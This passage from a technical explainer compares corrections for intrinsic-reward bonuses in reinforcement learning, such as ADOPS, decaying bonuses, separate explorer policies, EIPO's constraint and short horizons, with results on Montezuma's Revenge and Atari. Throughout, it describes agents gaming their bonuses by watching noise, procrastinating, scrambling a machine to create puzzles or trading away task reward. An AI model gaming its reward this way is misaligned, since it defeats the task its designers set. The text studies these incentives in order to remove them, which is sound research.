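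That growth made the method fail in a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to RND bonuses in that game. When the bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the agent never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given worked best among the delays tested, but it still did significantly worse than plain RND.

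Subtracting a bonus from later reward to cancel it also requires that the bonus not depend on later actions. Otherwise, the agent's next action can change how much will be subtracted for a bonus it has already received. RND and most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but most empowerment bonuses do not.

The 2025 paper's own method, ADOPS, drops this condition and lets the bonus influence choices as long as it doesn't reverse the task's ranking. Suppose the agent's policy has an average task value of 10 in some state, and one action has a task value of 9 but an intrinsic value 5 above average. ADOPS cuts that action's bonus by slightly more than 4, so its total stays just below average. If the intrinsic value were only 0.5 above average, ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. ADOPS also raises the bonus of actions that are good for the task when their intrinsic value is too low.

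All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than plain RND, but the paper reports a statistically significant difference only for one that phases the correction in gradually (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that doesn't settle on a policy when a slightly different one is clearly better. Value estimates are poor early in training, and if the agent underrates a route it has never tried, ADOPS can cancel the bonus for trying it. This is a good reason to phase the correction in.

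### Decaying, separating and constraining the bonus

The simplest alternative is to shrink the bonus to zero during training. The final objective then contains only the task reward, so it doesn't reward the finished agent for watching static or procrastinating. Until then, every incentive of the original bonus remains, and exploration ends on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has found anything. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues reduced the weight of an RND bonus to zero by the midpoint of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

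A second approach trains two policies. One explores for the bonus and collects data, and the other learns the task from that data. The task policy has no incentive to pursue the bonus, but the explorer still does, and it can do lasting damage during training, such as breaking a vase. The task policy also has to learn from situations it might never have entered itself, which is harder than learning from its own attempts. Some versions therefore penalize the two policies for behaving too differently, which can limit exploration.

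The third approach is a constraint. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the agent maximize task reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so their method, EIPO, trains a second policy on task reward only and uses it as the benchmark. The agent's reward becomes

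(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and α rises whenever the agent earns less task reward than the benchmark. If a distraction offers 3 units of bonus and costs 1 unit of task reward, the agent gives it up once α exceeds 2.

In one test, a goal at the top of a map gave a reward of 1 per step, while objects that changed places in every episode kept the bottom corridor novel. The corridor distracted an ordinary RND agent. With EIPO, α fell for the first half million steps while the agent explored, then rose after the agent found the goal.

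Chen and colleagues then compared the approaches on 61 Atari games. RND had a 49% chance of beating an agent without a bonus, because it helped in some games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and hurt in others, such as *James Bond*. EIPO had a 65% chance, and a 59% chance of beating RND with a decaying bonus. On the games where RND beat the agent without a bonus, the average scores relative to plain PPO were:

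| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus (RND) | 384.6 | 85.6–756.7 |
| Decaying bonus | 383.8 | 84.2–753.2 |
| Separate policies, kept close together | 1.5 | 1.1–2.1 |
| Constrained bonus (EIPO) | 435.6 | 109.5–874.9 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the constant, decaying and constrained bonuses. Decay did no visible harm here, unlike in the experiment by Forbes and colleagues, perhaps because the schedules differed. The separate policies that scored low were penalized for drifting apart. An explorer that has to stay close to a policy that has found nothing will probably find nothing either, so the result is weak evidence about full separation.

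EIPO removes the incentive to trade task reward for bonus only to the extent that the benchmark policy is good. If that policy is stuck on a poor strategy, the constraint protects only its poor score. The bonus also still decides between policies that earn equal task reward, so an agent that can stay near the skulls without losing points satisfies the constraint. EIPO makes exploration easier than a fixed schedule does, because α can fall again when the agent needs to explore. However, it requires training a second policy, and its gains were less consistent when the bonus used action-predicting features.

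### Counting only the next bonus

A designer can also shorten the horizon over which the agent counts the bonus, without changing the bonus itself. Suppose an agent receives a bonus for prediction error and has two steps left. It can inspect a machine twice, for bonuses of 1 and then 0.5, or it can first scramble the machine's settings, for no bonus, and then inspect the result for a bonus of 2.

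| Plan | First bonus | Second bonus | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, then inspect | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Scramble, then inspect | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 |

The agent scrambles the machine only if γ is above ⅔. With a shorter horizon, it has no reason to create puzzles for itself, forget what it knows or postpone a discovery.

Shortening the horizon doesn't remove immediate incentives. Static is as attractive at γ = 0 as at γ = 0.9. Procrastination can also persist if the designer shortens the horizon only for the bonus. This is easy when the agent estimates task value and bonus value separately, as RND agents commonly do. With a task discount of 0.99, waiting one step before collecting a reward of 1 reduces its discounted value by 0.01. If the bonus for waiting is 0.0125, the agent waits, even though it counts no bonus beyond the next one.

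A short horizon weakens exploration, because an agent that looks one step ahead has no incentive to head for a new room ten steps away. It can also stop a later penalty from offsetting a bonus. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1.11 ten steps later cancels a bonus of 1. An agent that discounts by 0.5 per step values that penalty at only 0.001, so it keeps almost the full incentive to collect the bonus. A short horizon also doesn't prevent selection from favoring long-term strategies. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, copying the most successful learners revived these strategies among agents with a discount factor of zero.

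Freezing a reward likewise removes the agent's motive to plan for later changes to it, but the one-state example from Mandal and colleagues shows that training can then settle on a suboptimal policy. The table lists the main trade-offs of these surrogates and corrections.

| Surrogate or correction | Incentive it removes | Incentive it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skill classifier (lower bound) | Inflating the score without distinguishable skills | Avoiding states the classifier hasn't seen |
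| Classifier plus disagreement bonus | Avoiding those states | Seeking states where the classifiers disagree |
| Learning progress (upper bound) | Watching noise indefinitely | Refuting models the agent already rejects |
| Noise subtraction | Watching noise, if the estimate is right | Avoiding places whose noise the estimate exaggerates |
| Frozen reward | Planning to change one's later rewards | Staying with a stable but inferior policy |
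| Repaid bonus | Giving up task reward for bonus, once the agent foresees the debt | Avoiding the end of an episode, early in training |
| ADOPS | Preferring actions that are worse for the task | Avoiding untried routes that the agent underrates |
| Decaying bonus | Pursuing the bonus after training | Collecting bonuses early, if the agent plans across training |
| Separate explorer | Pursuing the bonus during the task | Exploring with no task reward to restrain it |
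| Constrained bonus | Giving up known task reward for bonus | Pursuing the bonus wherever the task is indifferent |
| Short horizon for the bonus | Setting up later bonuses | Taking a small bonus now over a larger one later |
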